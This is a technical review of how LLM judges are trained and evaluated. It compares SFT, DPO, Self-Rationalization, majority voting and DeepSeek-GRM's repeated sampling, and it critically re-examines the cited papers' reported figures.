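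They trained judges from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, but used only the last two for MMLU-Pro. They did not train any judge on answers from its own base model.

A verdict counts as correct only if it survives swapping the two answers. If $x$ is an item, $\bar{x}$ the same item with the answers swapped, $\hat{V}$ the judge's verdict and $V^*$ the gold label, then accuracy over a test set $P$ is

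$$A = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{V}(x) = V^*(x) \text{ and } \hat{V}(\bar{x}) = V^*(\bar{x})\right].$$

A judge that flips a coin each time scores 25% on this measure, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero.

### The measures

Write $J_{\text{weak}}$ for a judge trained on weak generators' answers and $J_{\text{strong}}$ for one trained on strong generators' answers. The subscript on $A$ gives the answers in the test. Four measures concern a shift in the responses:

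$$\begin{aligned}
\text{FutureProof} &= A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}}) \\
\text{RefreshAdvantage} &= A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) \\
\text{BackCompatibility} &= A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}}) \\
\text{CompatibilityShift} &= A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}})
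\end{aligned}$$

FutureProof is negative if an old judge does worse on new answers. RefreshAdvantage is the gain from retraining on new answers, and BackCompatibility is how much the retrained judge gains or loses on old ones. CompatibilityShift compares the retrained judge's accuracy on old and new answers.

The fifth measure concerns a shift in the questions. It compares new answers to questions from the training set with answers to questions the judge has never seen:

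$$\text{QuestionGen}_t = A_{t,\,\text{unseen}}(J_t) - A_{t,\,\text{seen}}(J_t), \qquad t \in \{\text{weak}, \text{strong}\}.$$

### Accuracy on stronger models' answers

The table gives accuracy on unseen DeepScaleR questions. Differences in the text come from the unrounded figures.

| Judge | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
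|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 44.1% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT+DPO | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Ministral-8B, SFT+DPO | 56.7% | 53.3% | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 45.9% | 47.7% |
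| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-24B, SFT+DPO | 71.4% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

All nine judges trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The average drop was 3.0 points with SFT, 3.4 with DPO and 4.3 with both. Singh and colleagues conclude that current training methods don't produce judges that generalise reliably to more capable models.

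That conclusion seems too harsh, because the untrained models show the same loss. Before any fine-tuning, they scored 30.8%, 33.8% and 40.8% on weak answers and 27.8%, 29.1% and 38.0% on strong ones, so they lost 3.5 points on average. Most of what the judges learned from weak answers therefore carried over to strong ones. For example, DPO on weak answers raised Mistral-24B's accuracy by 27.8 points on weak answers and 27.3 points on strong ones.

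Strong models' mistakes are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, a study by an overlapping team, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 general-purpose models judge one another's answers one at a time. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to make surface errors such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

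On MMLU-Pro, the fine-tuned judges lost between 0.1 and 1.8 points, and the two untrained models lost 1.3 and 1.4. Each test set has 2,500 pairs, so the standard error is about one point for an accuracy near 50%, and about 1.4 points for the difference between two sets if they are independent. None of these losses is clearly distinguishable from zero, though all are in the same direction.

### Retraining on newer answers

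RefreshAdvantage is better evidence that the training answers matter, because it compares two judges on the same test. Retraining on strong answers helped every judge. On DeepScaleR, the gains for Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B were 0.3, 2.0 and 1.1 points with SFT; 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 with DPO; and 4.0, 7.6 and 5.9 with the two combined. Gains on MMLU-Pro ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 points.

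The paper's accuracy table shows the 7.6-point gain for Ministral-8B with the combined method, but its text attributes that gain to Mistral-24B with DPO and concludes that larger judges benefit more from new data. With DPO alone, one of the two smaller models gained the most.

The backward tests suggest that a judge learns something specific to the kind of answers it trains on, and that strong answers aren't just better training material in general. On weak answers, judges retrained on strong answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on weak ones. The retrained judges also did worse on weak answers than on strong ones in eight of nine cases, even though the untrained models did better on weak answers. A developer can still replace an old judge with a retrained one and lose little on old models.

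Retraining from scratch is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also took the DPO judges trained on weak DeepScaleR answers and gave them one more pass through the strong answers. They report that this nearly removes the benefit of starting again. The accuracies don't support that claim:

| Judge, tested on strong answers | Weak answers only | Weak, then strong | Strong answers from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
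| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The judges trained from scratch stayed 3.7 to 4.3 points ahead. The figures reported in the paper as the remaining advantage (3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points) are actually the continually trained judges' gains over the old judges.

Continual training narrowed the gap between weak and strong answers for all three judges, but for Ministral-8B this was because accuracy on weak answers fell by 1.1 points while accuracy on strong answers did not change. With $\beta = 0.1$ instead of 1.0, which let the judge move further from its starting point, both Mistral judges got worse on strong answers to new questions, by 1.7 and 3.0 points. They improved on strong answers to questions from the training set, which suggests the extra training partly taught them those particular questions.

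### Shifts during reinforcement learning

The answers a judge grades can also change while it is in use. When a judge supplies the reward for training another model, called the policy, each update to the policy changes its answers. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) argues that as the policy improves, its answers also become closer in quality, and judges are less reliable on close comparisons. The paper proposes updating the judge and the policy together, training the judge on the policy's latest answers.

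A judge's accuracy on a fixed test may not predict how well it works for training a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that reasoned before giving a verdict did better on fixed tests, but judges that gave only a verdict generally trained better policies. The researchers hypothesize that one reason could be that a policy's answers change during training. A learned reward model ranked the policies, and its preferences could also have shifted.

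*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports better results for a judge whose reward is its estimated probability that an answer is correct. The researchers checked these estimates against an answer key on 25,600 answers that a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, produced over the course of its training. The average gap between the judge's probabilities and the actual accuracy was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, a judge can be well calibrated and still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, so this result is compatible with the losses that Singh and colleagues measured.

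### Unseen questions

The losses on unseen questions are larger, and training causes them. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was lower on unseen questions than on seen ones for 17 of 18 combinations of base model, method and training answers. The largest loss was 10.2 points, for Mistral-24B trained on strong answers with the combined method. Untrained Mistral-24B's scores on the two sets differed by only 0.3 points, so the unseen questions weren't harder for it.

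The judges improved on both sets, but more on the questions they had trained on, so "loss" may be the wrong word. A likely reason for the difference is that they memorised some final answers. Every training item includes a correct answer, and a question's correct final answer stays the same when a generator writes a new solution. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve a problem themselves and compare the results, so remembering the answer would help.

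Singh and colleagues recommend training judges on the questions they are likely to face. If memorisation explains the gain, this advice has limited value, because a developer who has the correct answers could often check new solutions against them directly. The result is probably more useful as a warning that testing a judge on questions from its training data will overstate its ability.

### DPO compared with SFT

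If SFT judges generalised badly because they had never seen a wrong judgment, DPO should have reduced the losses. The next table shows DPO's result minus SFT's in each test, in percentage points. A positive number favours DPO, except in the retraining row, where it means DPO gained more from newer answers.

| Measure | DeepScaleR, Llama-3.1-8B | DeepScaleR, Ministral-8B | DeepScaleR, Mistral-24B | MMLU-Pro, Ministral-8B | MMLU-Pro, Mistral-24B |
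|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on strong answers after training on weak ones | −8.0 | +13.0 | +18.8 | +9.9 | +10.8 |
| FutureProof | −1.3 | +2.5 | −2.3 | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| RefreshAdvantage | +6.7 | +2.3 | +3.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| BackCompatibility | +2.1 | +4.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 | +1.5 |
| CompatibilityShift | −3.2 | −0.7 | −1.6 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| QuestionGen, weak answers | −2.5 | −2.5 | −3.3 | −1.6 | −2.2 |
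| QuestionGen, strong answers | +1.4 | −6.1 | −7.0 | −1.7 | −1.2 |

DPO made most judges much more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, but adding an SFT term to the loss fixed that. The judge trained with the combined loss beat the SFT judge by 13.4 points on strong answers. Wrong judgments were therefore useful training data in this experiment.

They did not make accuracy more stable when the answers came from stronger models. Some of the differences in FutureProof are positive and others negative, and with a standard error of around two points, they could all be noise. The retraining row shows that DPO also depended more on up-to-date answers than SFT did.

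DPO usually lost more accuracy than SFT on unseen questions, so Singh and colleagues say that SFT generalises best. But SFT had also gained less from training. For Mistral-24B trained on strong answers, DPO raised accuracy by 41.4 points on seen questions and 31.7 on unseen ones, while SFT raised it by 12.4 and 9.7. Both methods kept a little over three-quarters of their gain on unseen questions, where the DPO judge was still 22 points more accurate.

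### Items that the design excludes

As with Auto-J, a shortage of incorrect answers can't explain the SFT judges' losses, because every item contains one. But the weak training sets lacked stronger models' mistakes, and retraining on answers that included such mistakes helped.

The design excludes pairs in which both answers are right, both are wrong, or the better one is debatable. The researchers dropped a question for any generator that got all 20 attempts right or all 20 wrong, which left between 36% and 65% of the DeepScaleR questions, depending on the generator. They then kept only the items for which GPT-4o gave both a right and a wrong judgment. This removed the items it always judged correctly and the hardest ones, which it never judged correctly.

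Some confidently labeled cases are probably still doubtful. The answer key covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning counts as correct. The prompt even instructs judges to prefer the solution with the right answer when both have flawed reasoning.

The test pairs follow the same rule, so disagreement about the right verdict is unlikely to have caused the losses. But the study can't show whether training on ambiguous items would help. Testing this would require pairs such as two valid proofs of unequal clarity, with labels from several raters.

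## One judge trained four ways: supervised fine-tuning, voting, best-of-N and preference training

Trivedi and colleagues compared SFT, voting, best-of-N and DPO on one judge model. Silva and colleagues base their criticism of SFT mainly on this work. In the full method, called Self-Rationalization, a fine-tuned judge writes several judgments of each item, and DPO then makes the better ones more likely.

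The resulting judge clearly beat the SFT judge, while voting and best-of-N made almost no difference. But a judge trained with SFT on scores alone, with no rationales and no wrong judgments, closed nearly half of the gap between those two judges on the main benchmark. So the lack of wrong judgments probably explains only part of the SFT judge's weaker performance.

### How Self-Rationalization works

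Trivedi and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on Feedback-Collection, where each item is a single answer with a score from 1 to 5 and a rubric that defines the scores, and another on Preference-Collection, which has pairs of answers. They then merged the weights of the two copies into one judge.

This judge then wrote ten judgments for each of 5,000 items from the training data, giving its rationale before the score. The researchers paired better judgments with worse ones and used DPO to train the judge on the pairs. They repeated the cycle with the improved judge and 500 items. The items already had gold labels, so the method needed no new human labels.

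They tried three ways to decide which judgment in a pair is better. The first and simplest prefers a judgment whose score matches the gold label over one whose score doesn't, optionally requiring a minimum difference (margin) between the two scores. The second asks the judge to rate its own judgments from 1 to 5 for accuracy and reasoning, and prefers the higher-rated one. The third ignores the gold label and prefers judgments that give the most common score.

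### From ten judgments to a preference pair

One item in the paper asks how a corporate executive should greet and talk to Japanese business partners. The answer being judged recommends waving or shaking hands, keeping conversations casual and avoiding silence, and says gifts aren't a big deal. Under the rubric, a score of 2 means minimal awareness of local customs with several errors, and a 4 means only a minor oversight.

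Suppose that the gold label is 2 and that the judge's ten scores are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. (These scores are invented.) The pairing rules would then give:

| Rule | Preferred score | Rejected scores | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label, margin of at least 1 | 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 21 |
| Gold label, margin of at least 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Majority vote, no margin | 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 24 |
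| Majority vote, margin of at least 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

With the gold label and a margin of 2, the preferred judgment might criticize the advice on casual conversation and gifts and give a score of 2. The rejected one might praise the advice to learn some Japanese phrases, leave out the errors and give a score of 4.

The majority vote is wrong here. Training on it without a margin would teach the judge to reject the three judgments with the correct score. A margin of 2 prevents this, because those judgments are only one point away from the majority score.

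A margin also affects which items the judge trains on. If all ten scores were 2 or 3, a margin of 2 would leave no pairs. If a judge misses by two points or more 5% of the time, only about 40% of items will have such a miss among their ten samples, so most items would drop out. Training therefore concentrates on items where the judge sometimes makes a large error.

### Results for the four methods

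Trivedi and colleagues used three benchmarks. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs of answers, and the judge has to pick the better answer in each pair. BiGGen Bench has single answers to 77 kinds of task, with scores from humans and GPT-4. Feedback Bench resembles the SFT data but has new rubrics. Its gold scores come from GPT-4. The last three columns give the correlation between the judge's scores and the gold scores.

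| Judge | RewardBench | BiGGen, human scores | BiGGen, GPT-4 scores | Feedback Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 66% | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| SFT | 68% | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| SFT, vote over 5 judgments | 68% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Best-of-10 | 67% | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| SFT, then one round of DPO (8,000 items) | 73% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Self-Rationalization, two rounds | 76% | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

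SFT helped a lot on Feedback Bench but added only two points on RewardBench, where DPO then added most. This fits the claim that SFT judges generalise poorly. The eight-point lead on RewardBench is far larger than the sampling error of about one point. However, Trivedi and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

The best-of-N judge is the most useful comparison. Its extra training used only the SFT judge's samples that matched the gold label, whereas DPO also used the wrong ones. The difference between their scores, 67% and 73%, is therefore the paper's best evidence that including wrong judgments in training helps. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the paper doesn't give the number of items used for best-of-N.

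Trivedi and colleagues didn't try best-of-N at inference, where a reward model would choose among finished judgments. They also didn't apply voting to the DPO judge, so the study can't show whether voting and DPO complement each other.

The SFT judge may also be a weak baseline. Prometheus 2 7B, an earlier SFT judge built from the same two datasets with the same merging step, scored 72% on RewardBench. The evidence is mixed for Trivedi and colleagues' claim that their judge also beats larger models. The larger Prometheus 2 8x7B scored 74% on RewardBench. On BiGGen, it tied with Self-Rationalization on the human scores and did slightly better on the GPT-4 scores (0.67 against 0.65).

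On RewardBench, Self-Rationalization raised accuracy compared with SFT from 79% to 88% on ordinary chat, from 65% to 74% on reasoning and from 82% to 86% on safety. On Chat-Hard, which consists mostly of LLMBar's pairs, SFT had lowered accuracy from 56% to 53%, and Self-Rationalization only brought it back to 56%, when guessing would give 50%. Many of these pairs have a worse answer that looks more polished, so training on wrong judgments doesn't seem to have stopped the judge from relying on appearances.

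SFT still helped when the judge also learned from wrong judgments through DPO. When the researchers skipped SFT and applied DPO directly to Llama, the judge scored 67% on RewardBench and 0.44 on BiGGen's human scores, compared with 73% and 0.50 for one round of DPO after SFT.

### The effect of rationales

Trivedi and colleagues also trained an SFT judge to give only a verdict. It scored 72% on RewardBench, compared with 69% for the SFT judge with rationales in the same set of tests and 76% for Self-Rationalization. Voting raised the verdict-only judge's score to 73%. On BiGGen, this judge did slightly worse than the judge with rationales on human scores (0.47 against 0.49) and slightly better on GPT-4 scores (0.62 against 0.60).

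Trivedi and colleagues explain that long rationales dilute the training signal from the score, as the earlier loss calculation illustrated. DPO may help partly by restoring that signal, since the researchers chose the preference pairs by their scores. If so, some of DPO's advantage has little to do with showing the judge bad reasoning.

Trivedi and colleagues write that the DPO judge does significantly worse than the SFT judge when both are asked for a score without a rationale, but their table shows the reverse on RewardBench, where DPO gets 74% and SFT 69%. DPO keeps most of its gain on that benchmark. On BiGGen's human scores, the gain disappears, with both judges at 0.48. Writing a rationale seems to matter more when the judge has to apply a detailed rubric.

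A later system from Apple shows a similar pattern. In *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026) trained one module to write an explanation and another to predict the human rating after reading it. They trained the explainer first with SFT on a teacher's explanations, then with RL that rewarded explanations that made the rating module assign a higher probability to the actual human rating. The table gives correlations with human ratings, with Gemma-2-9B as the base model.

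| Task | Rating only | Explanations from SFT | Explanations after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of attempts to elicit harmful instructions | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Readers' ratings of books | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of news summaries | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

On the first two tasks, explanations copied from the teacher were no better than no explanations until RL made them useful. Only the summary task tested the models on a different kind of text from their training data, which was summaries of Reddit posts. On that task, SFT explanations gave most of the benefit and RL added less than 0.02. This is some evidence that SFT on rationales can help a judge generalise, even when the training data includes no wrong judgments.

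### Which wrong judgments help

The way Trivedi and colleagues formed the pairs made a large difference:

| Pairs used for DPO | RewardBench | BiGGen, human scores | BiGGen, GPT-4 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 68% | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Gold label, margin of at least 2 | 75% | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gold label, margin of at least 1 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Majority vote, margin of at least 2 | 72% | 0.51 | 0.64 |
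| The judge's own ratings | 68% | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The judge trained with a margin of 1 did worse on BiGGen than the SFT judge. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preference data is critical. A more specific explanation is that many one-point differences in score aren't errors. Two careful raters could easily give the same answer a 3 and a 4, and DPO would then teach the judge that one of those scores was wrong. But the smaller margin also produces more pairs, so the amount of training may have contributed.

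Trivedi and colleagues blame noisy labels for the weaker results of pairs from the majority vote, but on BiGGen these pairs did surprisingly well, nearly matching pairs from the gold label. As in the example about Japan, a margin of 2 keeps correct judgments from being marked as rejected when the majority is off by one point. Avoiding close calls may therefore matter more for scoring than having an accurate label for every item. A majority-vote run with a margin of 1 would help test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

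The judge's own ratings added almost nothing. Trivedi and colleagues found that the SFT model could not rate judgments and favoured those that gave higher scores. In the Japan example, it would tend to choose the two judgments that gave a 4. Another variant, called "rationale-judge" in the table, reached 71% on RewardBench and 0.51 on BiGGen's human scores, but the paper doesn't explain how it differs.

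A stronger model might do this job better. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) used DPO to train a model on mathematics problems and compared different ways of ranking the model's solutions. Accuracy rose by 7.7% when a strong judge ranked them, but by only 1.5% when the model ranked its own. It fell by 0.1% when the rankings were random.

### The human test of the rationales

In their survey, Silva and colleagues repeat a 62% win rate for the rationales from Self-Rationalization. Trivedi and colleagues describe this as an average against models trained with SFT. Volunteers preferred the new rationales to the SFT judge's in 55% of cases and to the best-of-N judge's in 69%, and the 62% appears to be the mean of these two quite different results.

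Three volunteers, none of them computer science researchers, compared the rationales side by side without knowing which judge had written them. The paper doesn't report how many items they rated. They would have needed roughly 385 independent comparisons to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%. The volunteers could also declare ties, so the SFT judge may have won fewer than 45% of the comparisons.

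The test covered only items to which both judges had given the same score. This kept the volunteers from choosing a rationale because they agreed with its score. But it also excluded every item on which DPO had changed the score, so the test can't show that better rationales led to better verdicts.

One of the published examples raises doubts about what the volunteers were measuring. A user asks which medical inventions in a list have an impact factor of at least 8. The answer includes penicillin and the X-ray machine but wrongly adds the stethoscope and the light bulb. Under the rubric, this kind of answer should get a 2, but both judges gave it a 1. All three volunteers preferred the more detailed rationale, even though it wrongly states that the answer identifies no qualifying invention. The other rationale is also wrong, because it states that the answer left out penicillin.

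Explanations can also improve a judge's ratings without looking much better to a reader. Ghari and colleagues used another model to check whether explanations were useful. On the safety task, it accepted 83.7% of the SFT explanations and 84.6% of the RL explanations, but the RL explanations led to noticeably better ratings.

### Later evidence

Trivedi and colleagues trained judges of only one size, 8 billion parameters, on one family of training data, so their results only weakly support a general claim about SFT. Other developers have since adopted similar methods. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) starts from the same Llama model, and *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) uses DPO after SFT, as Trivedi and colleagues do. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* presented its own version at about the same time as theirs. But adoption is little evidence that the gains come from training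 on wrong judgments. Testing that requires a comparison on matched data.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, made such a comparison using about 10,000 pairs of answers to reasoning problems. They started from CompassJudger-7B, already a trained judge, and collected both right and wrong judgments from Llama-3.1-70B. They counted a verdict as correct only if it still favored the same answer after the two swapped positions.

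| Judge | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-7B | 49.1% | 37.7% |
| After SFT | 42.9% | 33.0% |
| After DPO | 46.6% | 38.8% |
| After RL | 56.9% | 45.0% |

DPO beat SFT on both benchmarks. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the difference there could be noise, but the 5.9-point difference on ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs, probably isn't. Still, DPO hardly improved the original judge, while RL, which learns from the judge's own attempts, improved it substantially.

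Xu and colleagues suspect that the teacher's judgments were too different from the judge's own and that the teacher's ability limited what the judge could learn. It may therefore have been important that Trivedi and colleagues used the judge's own mistakes. Doing so can't be essential, since DPO with judgments from GPT-4o made most of Singh and colleagues' judges much more accurate.

A comparison on legal material favours DPO more strongly. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), SFT raised accuracy by 3.5 points on ContextualJudgeBench and 1.9 points on a second test set, while DPO raised it by 15.9 and 35.3 points with the same data and training settings. However, the comparison gives DPO an advantage. SFT used only the preferred responses, while the tests measured whether the model ranked preferred responses above rejected ones, which is almost exactly what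 DPO trains it to do.

Trivedi and colleagues didn't test ambiguous items separately, so none of this shows that DPO helps with them, which is the other part of the survey's claim. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives some reason to expect the opposite. It used SFT and DPO to train Qwen3-4B on the same questions and classification tasks, and found that SFT gave well-calibrated confidence while DPO made calibration worse.

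The two losses suggest why. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, and the judge outputs a bare verdict. The SFT loss is lowest when the judge gives A a probability of 0.7. If every rater's choice becomes a DPO pair, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\beta d = \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85,$$

where $d$ is the change in the log-odds of A relative to the frozen copy. The study used $\beta = 0.05$, which gives $d \approx 17$. A judge that started at even odds would end up giving A a probability of more than 0.9999999. Training usually stops well before this point, but it pushes the judge towards near-certainty on an item that divides the raters.

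## Voting over repeated judgments: what self-consistency adds and where it stops

Trivedi and colleagues' SFT judge scored 68% on RewardBench whether they used a single judgment or the most common score from five. Voting has helped other judges more, but rarely by more than a few points. It corrects a judge's occasional mistakes but reinforces its usual ones, so the gain depends on the proportion of each.

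### How accuracy changes with the number of votes

Suppose that a judge chooses between two verdicts and gets a particular item right with probability $p$. If it judges the item $N$ times, $N$ is odd and the attempts are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$M_N(p) = \sum_{j=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{j} p^j (1-p)^{N-j}.$$

If a judge gets an item right with probability $p$, the majority of three independent votes is right with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. The change from a single vote is $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. The largest gain is about 9.6 percentage points, on items that the judge gets right about 79% of the time.

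A real test set mixes easy and hard items. The table shows what happens if a judge is right 90% of the time on half the items and 40% of the time on the rest.

| Votes per item | Easier half | Harder half | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 26.7% | 63.3% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 15.4% | 57.7% |
| Very many | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

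Three votes gain 7.2 points on the easier items and lose 4.8 on the harder ones. Adding more votes barely improves results on the easier items but keeps making them worse on the harder ones. A developer would therefore conclude that voting helps after trying three votes, but that it does serious damage after trying 25. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports real losses of this kind, with majority voting hurting small models on most hard science problems.

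Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the limit in the last row the *modal ceiling*. As the number of samples grows, the winning answer to each problem settles on the model's most likely answer, or mode. Accuracy on a test set therefore approaches the share of problems whose mode is correct, which is one half in the example.

They measured this ceiling on 500 mathematics problems, sampling 256 answers to each from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A single answer was right about 27% of the time. Voting over about 64 answers raised accuracy to 45%, and adding more changed little. For 88% of the problems, at least one of the 256 answers was correct, so the model could often produce a correct answer that the vote failed to pick.

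More than half of that 45% came from problems that the model got right less than half the time. The correct answer still won because the wrong answers were scattered over many values. A pairwise judge that can't declare a tie doesn't get this benefit, since every wrong vote goes to the same verdict. This is a good reason not to expect judges to match the 18-point gain that Wang and colleagues at Google found on GSM8K. Pointwise scores leave more room for wrong votes to scatter, though probably less than answers to mathematics problems.

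The assumption that the attempts are independent seems to hold. Bay and Yearick compared five sampling sessions and found that a model's chance of solving a given problem barely varied between them (the correlation was about 0.0007). But if the model favours a wrong answer, drawing more independent samples only makes that answer more likely to win the vote.

Bay and Yearick also describe a *correlation ceiling*, which limits how well repeated runs can measure a model's accuracy and has no bearing on which answer wins the vote. Two attempts at the same item tend to succeed or fail together because the item is easy or hard for the model. If $\rho$ is the correlation between them, $n$ attempts per item give as much information about average accuracy as

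$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and this number can't exceed $1/\rho$. In the example, the success rates of 0.9 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.0625, and a single verdict has a variance of $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$, so $\rho$ is about 0.27 and the ceiling is 3.6. Running the judge a thousand times on every item would measure its average accuracy no better than running it once on 3.6 times as many items. On two mathematics benchmarks, Bay and Yearick found values of $\rho$ between 0.41 and 0.61, which put the ceiling at about two. A developer who wants to know how good a judge is should usually spend the money on more items.

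### DeepSeek-GRM

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, designed a judge called DeepSeek-GRM for repeated sampling. It has 27 billion parameters and is based on Google's Gemma-2-27B. The judge reads a question and one or more answers, then writes principles, which are the criteria it will apply to that item. It then writes a critique of the answers and scores each one from 1 to 10.

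A small preliminary test suggested that the choice of principles matters. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, the untuned Gemma model scored 59.1% without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. It reached 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o, filtered to keep those that had led to correct scores. The filter used the gold labels, which a judge in use would not have, so the last figure shows only how much good principles could help.

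Liu and colleagues trained the judge in two stages, starting with SFT with rejection sampling. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote three judgments of each item, and the researchers dropped items as too easy if all three were right. For some items, they also showed the model the gold label and kept the resulting judgment if it was correct. The second stage was RL, with a reward of 1 when the judge gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise.

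When the judge is in use, it writes $k$ separate judgments of an item, each with its own principles and with the answers in a new random order. If $S_{i,j}$ is the score of answer $i$ in judgment $j$, its final score is

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}.$$

Summing scores across judgments, which Liu and colleagues call voting, is closer to averaging. Suppose three judgments give answer A scores of 7, 7 and 4 and answer B scores of 6, 6 and 8. A scores higher in two of the three judgments, but B has the higher total, 20 to 18. Summing makes ties less common, because a total over 32 judgments can take any value from 32 to 320.

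The researchers added a second model, a meta reward model, that reads a judgment and estimates whether it is correct. The system keeps the half of the judgments with the highest estimates and sums only their scores. The meta reward model learned from judgments labelled right or wrong, which SFT leaves out of a judge's own training.

The next table gives average accuracy over four test sets. At temperature zero, a model always takes its most likely next token, so its output doesn't vary. The repeated judgments used a temperature of 0.5, which makes the output partly random.

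| Judge | One judgment, temperature 0.5 | One judgment, temperature zero | 8 judgments | 32 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judge on the same base model | 67.0% | 67.8% | 67.6% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-GRM after SFT only | 67.8% | 68.8% | 69.3% | not reported |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM with the filter | – | – | 72.0% | 72.8% |

Liu and colleagues measure their gains against the first column and report 3.1 points from summing 32 judgments and 4.9 points with the filter. But a user who wants only one judgment can set the temperature to zero and get 69.9% accuracy. Compared with that, summing 32 judgments adds 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the filter. About two-thirds of the reported gain from plain summing therefore makes up for accuracy lost by sampling at random.

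The pairwise judge did slightly worse when it took the most common of eight verdicts than when it gave one judgment at temperature zero. Using temperature zero as the baseline also weakens the claim that RL made DeepSeek-GRM much better suited to repeated sampling. Eight judgments added 1.5 points before RL and 2.7 after it compared with a single random judgment, but only 0.5 and 0.7 compared with one at temperature zero.

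Liu and colleagues suggest that repeated sampling works because the judge considers the answers from a different perspective with each set of principles. A version of the judge that wrote no principles scored 67.5% at temperature zero and 68.0% with eight judgments. Principles clearly made the judge more accurate, but the gain from extra judgments was nearly the same without them.

The results also differ by type of task. On a set of questions with objectively correct answers, including mathematics and code, the judge scored 59.8% at temperature zero, 60.4% with 32 judgments and 63.2% with the filter. A conventional reward model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base model scored 66.7%. The judge seems to make mostly the same errors each time on these questions, and summing its judgments can't remove them. The filter could help because it had learned which judgments tend to be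 wrong.

Filtering and summing work best together. When the system kept only the highest-rated of the 32 judgments, it scored 71.5%, hardly better than summing all of them. Summing the top eight gave 72.7%, and summing the top 16 gave 72.8%.

Liu and colleagues report that voting over 32 judgments from the 27B model roughly matched one judgment from a 671-billion-parameter version on RewardBench. They conclude that extra sampling can improve judging more than using a larger model. But the comparison gives the smaller judge an advantage, because the larger versions were trained without RL and on much less SFT data for judging.

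### Later measurements

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested voting on a harder task in *IF-RewardBench*. Their benchmark contains 842 sets of instructions, such as a request for a formal email of under 100 words, with about seven responses to each. People marked which constraints each response met, and the judge has to rank the responses accordingly. The measure is Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if the judge orders every pair of responses correctly and −1 if it reverses every pair.

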